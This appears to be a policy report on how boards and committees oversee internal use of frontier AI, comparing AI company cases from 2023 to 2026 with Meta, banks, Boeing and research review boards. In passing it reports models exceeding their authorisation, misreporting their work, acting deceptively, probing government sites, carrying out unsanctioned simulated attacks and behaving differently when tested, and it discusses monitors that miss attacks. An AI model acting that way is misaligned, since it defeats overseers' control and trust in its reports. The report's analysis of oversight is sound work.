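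After OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, offered to hire them all. Many signatories were loyal to Altman or thought the directors had behaved recklessly, but they also had money at stake. His removal put in doubt a planned share sale that would have let them sell at a company valuation of about $86 billion. Investors also pressed hard for his return, and he was back after four days. Stokel-Walker notes that most of the directors who had removed him were soon leaving. Of the four, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

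The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman throughout, and no one overruled them. They gave way because a company without its employees would have done little for the mission they were trying to protect. An oversight board could face a smaller version of this problem. If the research division thinks a halt is foolish and its best people threaten to leave, the company's directors may, regardless of the charter, look for a way to lift the halt.

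Even so, Altman's dismissal is a poor example of a board losing a fight over safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to investigate, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had acted in haste, without warning key investors or letting Altman respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. Emmett Shear, briefly interim chief executive, also said that the directors had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety.

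Trust and safety are harder to separate than the review suggests. If a chief executive wrongly tells his directors that a safety board has approved a feature, they have a reason to distrust him and they also can't oversee safety. If Heron's board learned that the monitor had missed 10% of attacks when the company had reported 3%, it would not matter much whether an investigator called this a trust problem or a safety problem.

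The directors weakened their position by publishing almost no evidence, which left employees to choose between a popular leader and an unexplained accusation. They also started with the most drastic measure available. They could have first required written proof of every safety approval, which would have been unlikely to provoke a mass walkout. Temporarily restricting one model is far milder than dismissing the chief executive, so a board that did so would probably meet less resistance than these directors did.

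### Anthropic loosens its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it had promised not to train or deploy more capable models without adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the change as scaling back an earlier agreement to pause development in response to what its models could do. *TIME* reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

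Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often could not clearly establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had been slower to regulate than it had hoped when it wrote the first version in 2023. And some of the safeguards for the most dangerous models, such as protection against theft by hostile states, might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping training while competitors went ahead would not have helped anyone. The company kept the old standards as recommendations for the whole industry.

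This is the strongest form of the competitor argument against halts, and it may be right. If Anthropic stopped for a year, the next frontier model would probably come from another company. But the original promise was valuable because it applied when stopping would hurt Anthropic commercially. The competition it faced in 2026 was expected, and was the main reason anyone had wanted the promise. Anthropic removed the unconditional version before it had to keep the promise in a case where doing so could have lost it the lead.

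Anthropic's directors had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had no vote. If Anthropic followed this procedure, the directors approved the looser policy and the trustees at least knew about it. Neither group has objected publicly.

The reason for this silence is unclear. The directors and trustees may have pressed for changes in private, or sincerely agreed that a promise nobody could keep was worse than a weaker one. They may also have deferred to founders who know the technology better than they do. Whatever the reason, the people with the authority to insist on the promise let it go without being overruled, and protecting board members from dismissal does not prevent that.

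The change affects internal use more directly than the earlier cases do, because the old policy covered training and the storage of dangerous models as well as their release. Suppose Heron's developer had promised to keep it off until the monitor missed fewer than 1% of attacks. A similar revision would let the company use Heron while the monitor missed 3%, provided its leaders believed a rival was ahead. The oversight board could still vote against it, but would no longer have a published standard to cite. Under California law, the company could not be fined for breaking a promise it had withdrawn.

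### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

Six months later, OpenAI acted on a promise similar to the one Anthropic had weakened. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of any Critical model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that after the preliminary findings about Astra's hacking abilities, OpenAI slowed the model's development, as the framework required, and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

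The pause had several parts, which press coverage tended to treat as one. OpenAI stopped training for two weeks and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) notes that the company gave no date for resuming that run. According to Forlini, OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety.

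This case is the closest to internal deployment, because OpenAI restricted what its own researchers could do with its best model and accepted delays to its research. How much it gave up commercially is harder to judge. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued throughout, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause. Experts told Forlini that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The new monitoring is likely to cost far more because it is permanent.

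Management appears to have made the decision to pause. OpenAI names no board or committee in its announcement, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and vice president of research, Amelia Glaese, explained the pause to reporters. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership makes such decisions and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. Nothing public suggests that a board stopped executives who wanted to continue, though the committee may well have argued in private for a pause or asked for a longer one.

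The written rule probably still mattered. An employee who thought Astra too dangerous could point to a published promise, and executives who ignored it would have had to explain themselves to staff, customers and possibly California's attorney general. But executives decided whether the evidence was strong enough to trigger the rule, and they announced in the same month that they would rewrite the framework. Companies can tighten or loosen such documents, and Anthropic had just revised its own.

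Anthropic saw no need for a pause of its own, maintaining in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that its guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one. It could be right, since its models and security differ from OpenAI's. But no independent body ruled on the claim, and Anthropic was three months from selling shares to the public.

On 25 September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again. A second costly pause makes it less likely that the first was for show. But the condition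 for restarting is the company's own confidence, which nobody outside OpenAI can test.

Three days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This would give an oversight board a document to vote on, but it would restrain management only if the rule also required the board's approval.

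### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the day it published those guidelines, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The model was meant to power ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short in staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor.

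The announcement came at an awkward time for the company, a day before its annual developer conference, where Altman was due to give the main speech. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) reports that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. He considers the suspicion that OpenAI was only seeking publicity, and points out that investors had begun to react badly to talk of unsafe models, so the company had reason to expect the announcement to hurt it.

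However, OpenAI lost less than it would have by abandoning a whole generation of models. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, and OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model as GPT-6.1, so it kept most of what it had paid for. GPT-6 Astra also remained available, although the UK's AI Security Institute published results that same day in which it carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. A board with access to both sets of results would have been well placed to insist that OpenAI explain why GPT-6.1 failed the company's standard while GPT-6 Astra did not have to be withdrawn. There may be a good explanation, since GPT-6 Astra often seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation.

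Again, the public account is that management made the decision. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised, and quotes Jain, an employee. The Safety and Security Committee had clear authority here because the decision concerned a release, but it did not need to use that authority if management had already decided to hold the model back.

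Researchers outside the company welcomed the decision to halt the rollout but distrusted how it was made. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight of such decisions and a way to find out how they are made. Jackson credits OpenAI with making the right choice but thinks it negligent to rely on any private company to keep doing so, because the next company in the same position may have more to gain from going ahead. Jackson wants governments to provide an outside check.

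The decision also covered only the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI did not announce that its staff would stop using the model, and a company that plans to improve a model has to keep running it. A model that tends to exceed its authorisation and misreport its work is, if anything, more troubling when it writes research code than when it answers customers' questions. OpenAI may have later made a separate decision about internal use, but outsiders have no way of knowing.

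### What Anthropic's stock market listing changes

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026. Its new shareholders mostly can't vote out directors, as investors in most listed companies can, because the founders and the trust together control who sits on the board. An activist fund that wanted fewer safety restrictions could not force that change through at a shareholders' meeting.

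That protects the directors from only one kind of pressure. OpenAI's investors had no votes either, but the company needed their money. Its board was defeated in 2023 because investors and employees could threaten to take their money and labour elsewhere. Before the listing, some of Anthropic's investors already wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone down his warnings about AI, according to a report that Axios cites. Another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible.

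The listing adds a share price that everyone can see. If Heron's developer is worth $1 trillion and news of a month-long halt lowers the price by 3%, the loss on paper is $30 billion, fifty times the $600 million that the halt would cost at $20 million a day. Some of the fall may be justified, because investors have learned that the model is less reliable than they thought. But the fault existed before the halt revealed it, so the board should not count the whole $30 billion as a cost of stopping, though directors may find this hard to remember while the price is falling.

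Employees also watch the share price. Someone with $3 million in shares would lose $90,000 if the price fell 3% in a day. A falling price could therefore give employees a reason to join the founders in overruling Anthropic's trust. But being able to sell shares easily may make employees more independent. In 2023, OpenAI's employees needed a particular deal to go through before they could sell their shares. An Anthropic engineer who has already sold hers would risk much less money by supporting a halt or resigning over the lack of one.

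A stock market listing also creates legal duties that could help an oversight board. American securities law forbids companies from misleading investors, though it doesn't require them to announce every important event immediately. If Anthropic told investors that an independent committee approved each significant internal use of its AI, and executives had been bypassing the committee, shareholders could sue once the truth came out and the share price fell. They would be suing over their own losses rather than danger to the public, but the threat would still give management a reason to be accurate. It might also give the company's lawyers a reason to describe its safety procedures as vaguely as possible.

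Under Delaware's law on public benefit corporations, shareholders can sue to make directors balance profit against the company's stated purpose. In a private company, they need at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. A listing therefore lets many more people sue over whether Anthropic's directors are taking its mission seriously. An investor could also use the same right to argue that a long halt gave too little weight to profit. Courts generally accept decisions by informed directors with no personal interest in them, so neither kind of lawsuit would be easy to win, and a well-documented halt should survive.

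Secrecy also becomes harder to manage. If members of an oversight board know that the company's best model is off and investors don't, the members have inside information and could commit a crime by trading on it. This is another reason to bar them from owning shares. A quiet, precautionary halt might also force the company's lawyers to consider whether to tell investors, and a board that expects headlines may hesitate over a two-day stop that it would once have ordered without much thought.

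It is too early to see any of this in Anthropic's behaviour, because the company has been listed for little more than two weeks. The February revision came nine months before the listing, so the stock market cannot have caused it directly, though the prospect of a listing may have influenced the founders. ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) relays an interview, given before OpenAI's planned listing, in which Altman put safety above momentum and admitted to missteps. OpenAI could provide a useful comparison if it lists, by showing whether it still pauses training afterwards.

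### How much six cases can support

| Case | Power on paper | What the body knew | What happened | Who prevailed | Was internal use at issue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council, 2019 | Advice | Nothing yet | Google closed it before it met | The protesting staff | No |
| Joint safety board, 2022 | Approval of deployments | Nothing before the test | Microsoft tested first; by its account, approval came later | Microsoft | No |
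| OpenAI's directors, 2023 | Dismissal of the chief executive | Part of the story, largely from two executives | The directors dismissed Altman | Altman, with staff and investors | No |
| Anthropic's directors and trust, February 2026 | Approval of policy changes by the directors, after consulting the trust | Not published | Anthropic loosened its promise to pause | No known dispute | Partly |
| OpenAI's SSC, August 2026 | Oversight of development, of disputed extent | Not published | Management announced a pause | No known dispute | Yes |
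| OpenAI's SSC, September 2026 | Halting a release | Not published | Management shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | No known dispute | No |

A company or its leaders clearly acted against a safety body's decision, or without a decision they needed, in only two of these cases, and the body lost both times. Two losses are weak evidence about the next dispute. A body that won half of its disputes would lose two in a row a quarter of the time. One that won 80% would do so only 4% of the time, but this doesn't rule out a very reliable body, because the calculation assumes that outsiders hear about wins and losses equally often.

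The publicly known cases almost certainly don't represent everything safety bodies have done. The dismissal of a chief executive makes the front page, but a committee that asks for another month of testing and gets it has no reason to tell anyone. In a Fortune (2025) interview, Zico Kolter declined to say whether the Safety and Security Committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Without his later testimony about delayed releases, outsiders would have had no evidence that the committee had ever acted. That testimony is the best evidence of a safety body changing what a developer did, but nobody resisted the delays, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the chief executive had refused.

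A safety committee can also succeed without leaving a record, because an executive who expects it to refuse a request may never submit it. Members who expect to lose may also approve something they think is dangerous. The minutes would show no disagreement in either case.

The cases also differ too much to support a single conclusion. Google's council could only advise, while OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive. The joint board supervised two companies, and Anthropic's trustees had no vote on the policy. None of these bodies had both its own flow of information and the final decision on each internal use, as Stix and colleagues want for an oversight board. A defender of that design could fairly object that the earlier bodies failed because they lacked that combination, but OpenAI's board in 2023 had more legal power than any oversight board is likely to get, and it lasted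 four days after dismissing the chief executive.

Failures over internal use are probably even harder to see than successes. When Microsoft skipped a vote, members of the public were using the product, an employee talked to a director, and a former researcher talked to a newspaper. If a developer had put Heron to work without asking its board, the only people who knew might have been 40 engineers who were pleased to have it and so had little reason to report it.

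## The record of similar bodies outside AI

Six cases from a young and secretive industry provide little evidence, but other industries have tried similar bodies for longer, and outsiders have been able to study them. Meta has an outside board that can overrule its decisions on individual posts. American banks had risk committees before the financial crisis of 2008, and Boeing's directors set up a safety committee after two of its aircraft crashed. Universities have committees that must approve certain experiments before they begin.

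### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, announced its Oversight Board in 2018, after accepting that its executives should not settle the hardest questions about online speech alone. The Board's members are outsiders from many countries. If a user appeals Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up, the Board can take the case, and its ruling on that post binds the company. The Board also recommends changes to Meta's rules, sometimes in an advisory opinion on a policy. Meta must respond publicly within 60 days, but it can reject the recommendations.

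The Board's money is in an irrevocable trust, so Meta can't take back what it has committed if it dislikes a ruling, but it can still decide how much to add. Meta promised $130 million in 2019 and $150 million in 2022, but only $30 million in 2024. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), that last payment funds the Board through 2027, and the Board has also made budget cuts. Such a trust protects members against sudden retaliation, but they still know that the company will decide on the next payment.

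According to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, Meta has obeyed the Board's binding rulings, of which there have been more than 200. This is encouraging, but restoring one post costs Meta almost nothing, and anyone can check whether the post is back. Keeping Heron off would cost its developer $20 million a day on the invented figures used earlier, and nobody outside the company could see whether it was off. Meta's Board also chooses its cases. In 2024 it received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. A board for internal AI could not leave most of the important models unexamined.

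The record on recommendations is harder to read. By August 2025 the Board had made 317, and it put the share that Meta had implemented, was working on or described as existing practice at 74%. Published information demonstrated full implementation of only 60, or 19%, and partial implementation of another 47. Meta reported progress on 89 more. For a further 47, it reported that it had finished or was already doing the work, but published no proof. (These groups add up to slightly more than 74%.)

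Four months later, the Board said Meta had implemented 75% of its recommendations, without making those distinctions. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a figure of 80% of 326 recommendations, but this includes those whose feasibility the company is still "exploring". By that standard, a developer could claim to comply with an order to switch Heron off while still investigating whether it could do so.

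Meta can also change the rules the Board applies. On 7 January 2025 it announced that it would replace its US fact-checking programme with Community Notes (context that users add to posts) and loosen its rules on hateful speech. It didn't need the Board's consent. In April the Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its normal procedure.

Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, notes that the company later asked for advice on expanding Community Notes to the rest of the world. According to *Meta* (2026), a report on the German site FinanzNachrichten.de, the company was planning in September 2026 to test them in 16 Latin American countries, and the Board warned against abolishing independent fact-checks. The Board can publish such warnings, but it has no stronger power over policy. A developer's oversight board would have the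 same weakness if the company could rewrite its safety framework without the board's consent.

In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two members of Meta's Board, want an AI company's oversight body to have irrevocable funding, control over its own membership, and fixed, staggered terms that end early only for cause. It should make some binding decisions, publish its reasons, and judge the company by standards that the company can't change for convenience. Meta's Board uses international human rights law as such a standard. Yoshino and Lemos praise Anthropic's trust as innovative but criticise its near-total secrecy and its trustees' one-year terms.

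These conditions are sensible and largely match those that other writers propose for independence. Yoshino and Lemos have an interest in recommending their own model, though they admit that it is far from perfect. Strangely, their list includes no right to demand information from the company. The Board itself complains that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like". It can manage with limited access because it usually has the disputed post and the user's side of the story, but Heron's board would start with neither.

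Meta's Oversight Board seems to be effective because it has binding power over a narrow question and everyone can see whether the company complied. An AI oversight board could get binding power by contract or charter, but its own staff would have to check whether the developer complied.

### Risk committees at banks

A bank's risk committee is a group of directors who monitor how much risk the bank takes. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013), Ellul and Yerramilli examined whether banks with stronger risk management suffered smaller losses. The 72 listed US bank holding companies (firms that own banks) in their sample held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

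They scored each company's risk management for every year from 1994 to 2009 by combining six facts into an index. Four concerned the chief risk officer, who is responsible for risk across the company: whether the company had one, whether she was an executive officer, whether she was among its five best-paid people, and how her pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether any independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average. The index uses pay as a measure of power, on the theory that a bank that pays its risk officer little probably doesn't let her overrule its traders.

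Ellul and Yerramilli measured danger by "tail risk", the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7%. Companies with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk during the 2007 and 2008 crisis years, a smaller share of bad loans, and better profits and share returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk in the next. The pattern appears only after adjusting for differences such as size; the simple correlation was not statistically significant.

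It is much harder to show that strong risk managers caused the smaller losses. A cautious bank may take fewer risks and also pay its risk officer well, without one leading to the other. The banks hit hardest by the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade, which gives this explanation some support. To account for permanent differences in culture, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time. They also tested for changes in a bank's appetite for risk and concluded that these could not explain the whole result, but they acknowledge that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

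The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created something closer to an experiment by requiring listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compared the change in risk at banks that the law forced to act with the change at banks that had already complied. It also compared banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it.

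Neither method showed that a compulsory risk committee reduced risk. Weak evidence suggested that a compulsory chief risk officer increased it, perhaps because banks felt safer taking chances with one in place. Risk fell after Dodd-Frank passed, but it fell at banks in general, and the law also brought stress tests and limits on trading. The results apply most directly to banks near the thresholds, so they do not rule out a benefit at the largest banks.

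The two studies are compatible, because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how strong a bank's risk management was, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether the required committee and officer existed. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that banks did not become less risky when the law forced them to adopt a committee. Banks that had set one up voluntarily did have lower risk, especially when its members knew more about the subject, but that could again be because careful banks choose to have good committees. The paper also found that banks with a risk committee did no better in the financial crisis than those without, which conflicts with Ellul and Yerramilli's finding.

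Interviews with committee chairs suggested that the committees did more than approve whatever management proposed, but tasks required by regulators limited their time for monitoring. A committee that a developer forms to satisfy the White House Accord could have the same problem if it spends its meetings confirming that the auditor and internal team have filed their reports.

Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank all had separate risk committees when they collapsed in 2023. *Is Deference to Risk Committees Hazardous?* (Today's General Counsel, 2023) cites Richard Cassin, who suspects that the other directors deferred to these committees and stopped asking questions. This is only a guess. Silicon Valley Bank also had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, which fits the finding that the people behind a committee matter more than its existence.

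An AI developer could easily copy the features that went with lower risk. It could make the head of its internal deployment team an executive officer, pay her as much as the head of research, and put people who understand frontier models on the committee. Even banks often lacked the equivalent expertise. In Ellul and Yerramilli's sample, about 69% of the yearly observations had no independent director with financial experience on the risk committee. A developer would find it harder to copy the government supervision that banks are under. Examiners have the right to read a bank's files, whereas METR and the other assessors need an invitation to work inside a developer.

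### Boeing's directors and the 737 MAX

Boeing's directors had full legal authority but almost no information about safety. A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, software called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety.

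Zurn (2021) let the claim against the directors in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* proceed in Delaware's Court of Chancery. At that stage a judge has to accept the shareholders' factual allegations as true, and the case later settled, so no trial tested them. But much of the account came from Boeing's own minutes and emails.

Boeing's board had five standing committees, none of which oversaw aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk, but it concentrated on money and production and never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX between the start of the aircraft's development and its grounding. When the directors approved the aircraft in 2011, none of them asked how larger engines would affect its safety, according to three people who were there. Engineers could report worries to an internal Safety Review Board, but it had no way to pass them to the directors. The directors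 also never heard about a 2018 warning from a manager at the factory, who said he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft.

Boeing's directors did little more after the first crash. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, waited a week before emailing them, and then assured them that the fleet was safe. By then or soon afterwards, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had estimated that without a fix, the existing fleet would have a fatal MCAS crash every two to three years, and Boeing had reached the same conclusion in its own analysis. The directors' first call about the accident was optional. At their December meeting they spent five minutes on a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters, and in February, less than a month before the second crash, they decided to delay any investigation.

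Boeing's lawyers argued that the directors had monitored safety by following the FAA's certification of the aircraft. Zurn rejected this because complying with a regulator's rules does not mean that directors have their own system for hearing about danger. Reports sent at management's discretion are not enough either. The same reasoning would make it risky for a developer's directors to rely on an outside test of Heron or on the chief executive's occasional assurance that the monitor works.

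Boeing's board did much more to oversee safety after the second 737 MAX crash. In April 2019 it set up a temporary committee on aircraft design and policies, and it spent more than two hours of one meeting on the plane. In August it created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee. In September it approved a safety organisation that gave employees' complaints a route to the directors for the first time. The effort was uneven at first, and more than half of the temporary committee's 18 fact-finding sessions had only one director present.

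The directors settled the lawsuit for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*. Insurers paid, so the directors lost little. In January 2024, more than four years after the safety committee began its work, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. Federal investigators blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. Better reporting to directors had evidently not fixed the factory's problems. This one accident does not prove the committee useless, since it may have prevented others that nobody can count.

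Delaware law and the FAA both pushed Boeing's directors to act. The law made them personally answerable, and the FAA could ground the fleet over the company's objection, as it did three days after the second crash. A committee of directors at Anthropic or OpenAI would have the same legal duty, but an external board of experts would not. The duty may also be weaker for internal AI. Zurn stressed that aircraft safety was critical to Boeing's business and subject to outside regulation. A developer's lawyers could argue that hardly any regulation covers a model that only employees use. No agency certifies Heron before staff start using it, and none has standing responsibility for taking it out of use.

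### Committees that approve research

Institutional review boards (IRBs) are the closest of these bodies to the design in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, because they approve work inside an institution before it starts. American universities and hospitals need an IRB's approval for most government-funded research on people and most trials of new drugs. Congress acted in 1974, after the press exposed a study in Tuskegee, Alabama, in which government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. An IRB has at least five members, including someone who is not a scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. It can suspend a study it has already approved.

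The best feature of the federal rules is that a university's officials may stop a study the IRB has approved but may not go ahead with one it has refused. A developer could put the same rule in its oversight board's charter, so that the chief executive could switch Heron off after the board had approved it but could not switch it on after the board had refused. The IRB's example also suggests that a board can bind an institution without a majority of outsiders, provided its decisions have legal force.

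IRBs rarely refuse a study, and usually ask for changes instead. A low refusal rate could mean that researchers prepare careful proposals because they expect scrutiny, or that the board approves nearly anything. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested three commercial IRBs by sending them a proposal to study a fictitious medical device. The study would have poured about a litre of gel into patients' abdomens after surgery. Two of the boards rejected it, and the third, Coast IRB, approved it unanimously. According to figures from the congressional hearing, Coast had reviewed 356 proposals in five years and refused one.

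An AI oversight board's outside reviewers could use the same test, occasionally slipping in an invented request with a serious flaw, such as a monitor that nobody had tested against the model in question, to see whether the members noticed. The results would be more informative than the number of requests the board refuses.

Coast also had a conflict of interest, since it judged studies for companies that were its customers and could take their business elsewhere. University boards have conflicts too. Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed 574 members of academic IRBs for a 2006 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. About 36% had a relationship with industry in the past year, and 15% had seen a proposal from a company they had ties to or from its competitor. Of the members with such a conflict, roughly one in five said they always voted anyway. Federal rules barred members from reviewing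 projects in which they had a conflicting interest, so a rule in a charter is not enough unless somebody checks the votes.

The federal government rarely inspects institutional review boards (IRBs). In 2023 the GAO counted about 2,300 IRBs in the United States. Each year, the Food and Drug Administration had been inspecting an average of 133, and the other office that oversees IRBs aimed to make three or four routine inspections. At that rate, inspectors would reach the average board about once every 17 years. The GAO also found that the government had not worked out how to judge whether IRBs protect research participants.

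Inspections can lead to severe penalties, however. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, died after inhaling a chemical. Both the researcher and the IRB had missed evidence of its dangers in older scientific papers. Within weeks, federal officials suspended nearly all of the university's government-funded research on people. They found that the IRB had not discussed most proposals individually at its meetings. No AI developer risks losing its whole research programme because its oversight board was careless.

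Institutional biosafety committees do a similar job for genetic engineering. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires institutions that receive its funding for such work to have one, with at least two outside members. The committees decide which safeguards an experiment needs, using four standard levels of laboratory containment. Many companies without NIH funding follow the rules voluntarily, and their position is closer to that of AI developers.

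These committees have often been weak. In the 2000s the Sunshine Project, a small campaign group, asked hundreds of institutions for their committees' minutes and found that some committees hardly ever met. It also found that Texas A&M University had failed to report a worker's 2006 infection with *Brucella*, a dangerous bacterium. The government suspended the university's research on the most dangerous pathogens only after the group had requested the records, and the university later paid a $1 million fine. Since June 2025, NIH has required institutions to publish the minutes. An AI oversight board could do the same at little expense, with the secret parts removed.

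### Speed and agreed measures of safety

| Body | Usual pace | What it measures safety against | Who can act if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | Weeks or months for a case | Meta's published rules and human rights law | Meta |
| Bank risk committees | About five meetings a year in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample | Loan losses, capital and market prices | Bank supervisors |
| Boeing's safety committee | Periodic meetings, with regular reports between them | Certification standards and accident records | The FAA |
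| Review boards for research on people | Often weeks for a full review | Federal criteria for approval and evidence of side effects | Federal agencies |
| Biosafety committees | Often weeks; some low-risk work can start on notice | Four levels of containment | NIH and other agencies |

All of these bodies are too slow for an emergency like the one in OpenAI's sandbox. Most of them also judge something fairly fixed, such as a post, an aircraft design or a written plan for an experiment, whereas Heron keeps changing.

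The research committees have still found ways to save time. One experienced IRB member can approve a low-risk study alone, although only the full board can refuse one. Biosafety rules let some low-risk experiments begin as soon as the researcher notifies the committee. A researcher who sees an immediate danger to a volunteer can change the study without waiting for the IRB. An AI oversight board could similarly let Heron start summarising meetings as soon as the developer notifies the board, require a full vote before Heron can access training code, and let staff restrict Heron at any time.

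The lack of agreed measures is a harder problem. A bank's directors can see bad loans, and aircraft engineers have decades of accident records, but Heron's board has no accepted standard for judging the monitor's 3% failure rate. A court or regulator would therefore have no obvious way to tell whether the board had decided correctly.

NIH faced some of the same uncertainty in 1976, when it issued its first rules on genetic engineering before anyone knew how dangerous the work was. It started with strict containment and relaxed the rules over the years as experiments proved safer than people had feared. A developer could likewise define a few standard levels of permissions and monitoring, start every new model at the strictest, and let the board relax the restrictions as evidence came in. That evidence would be harder to trust than NIH's, though, because Heron, unlike a bacterium, may behave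 differently when it is being tested.
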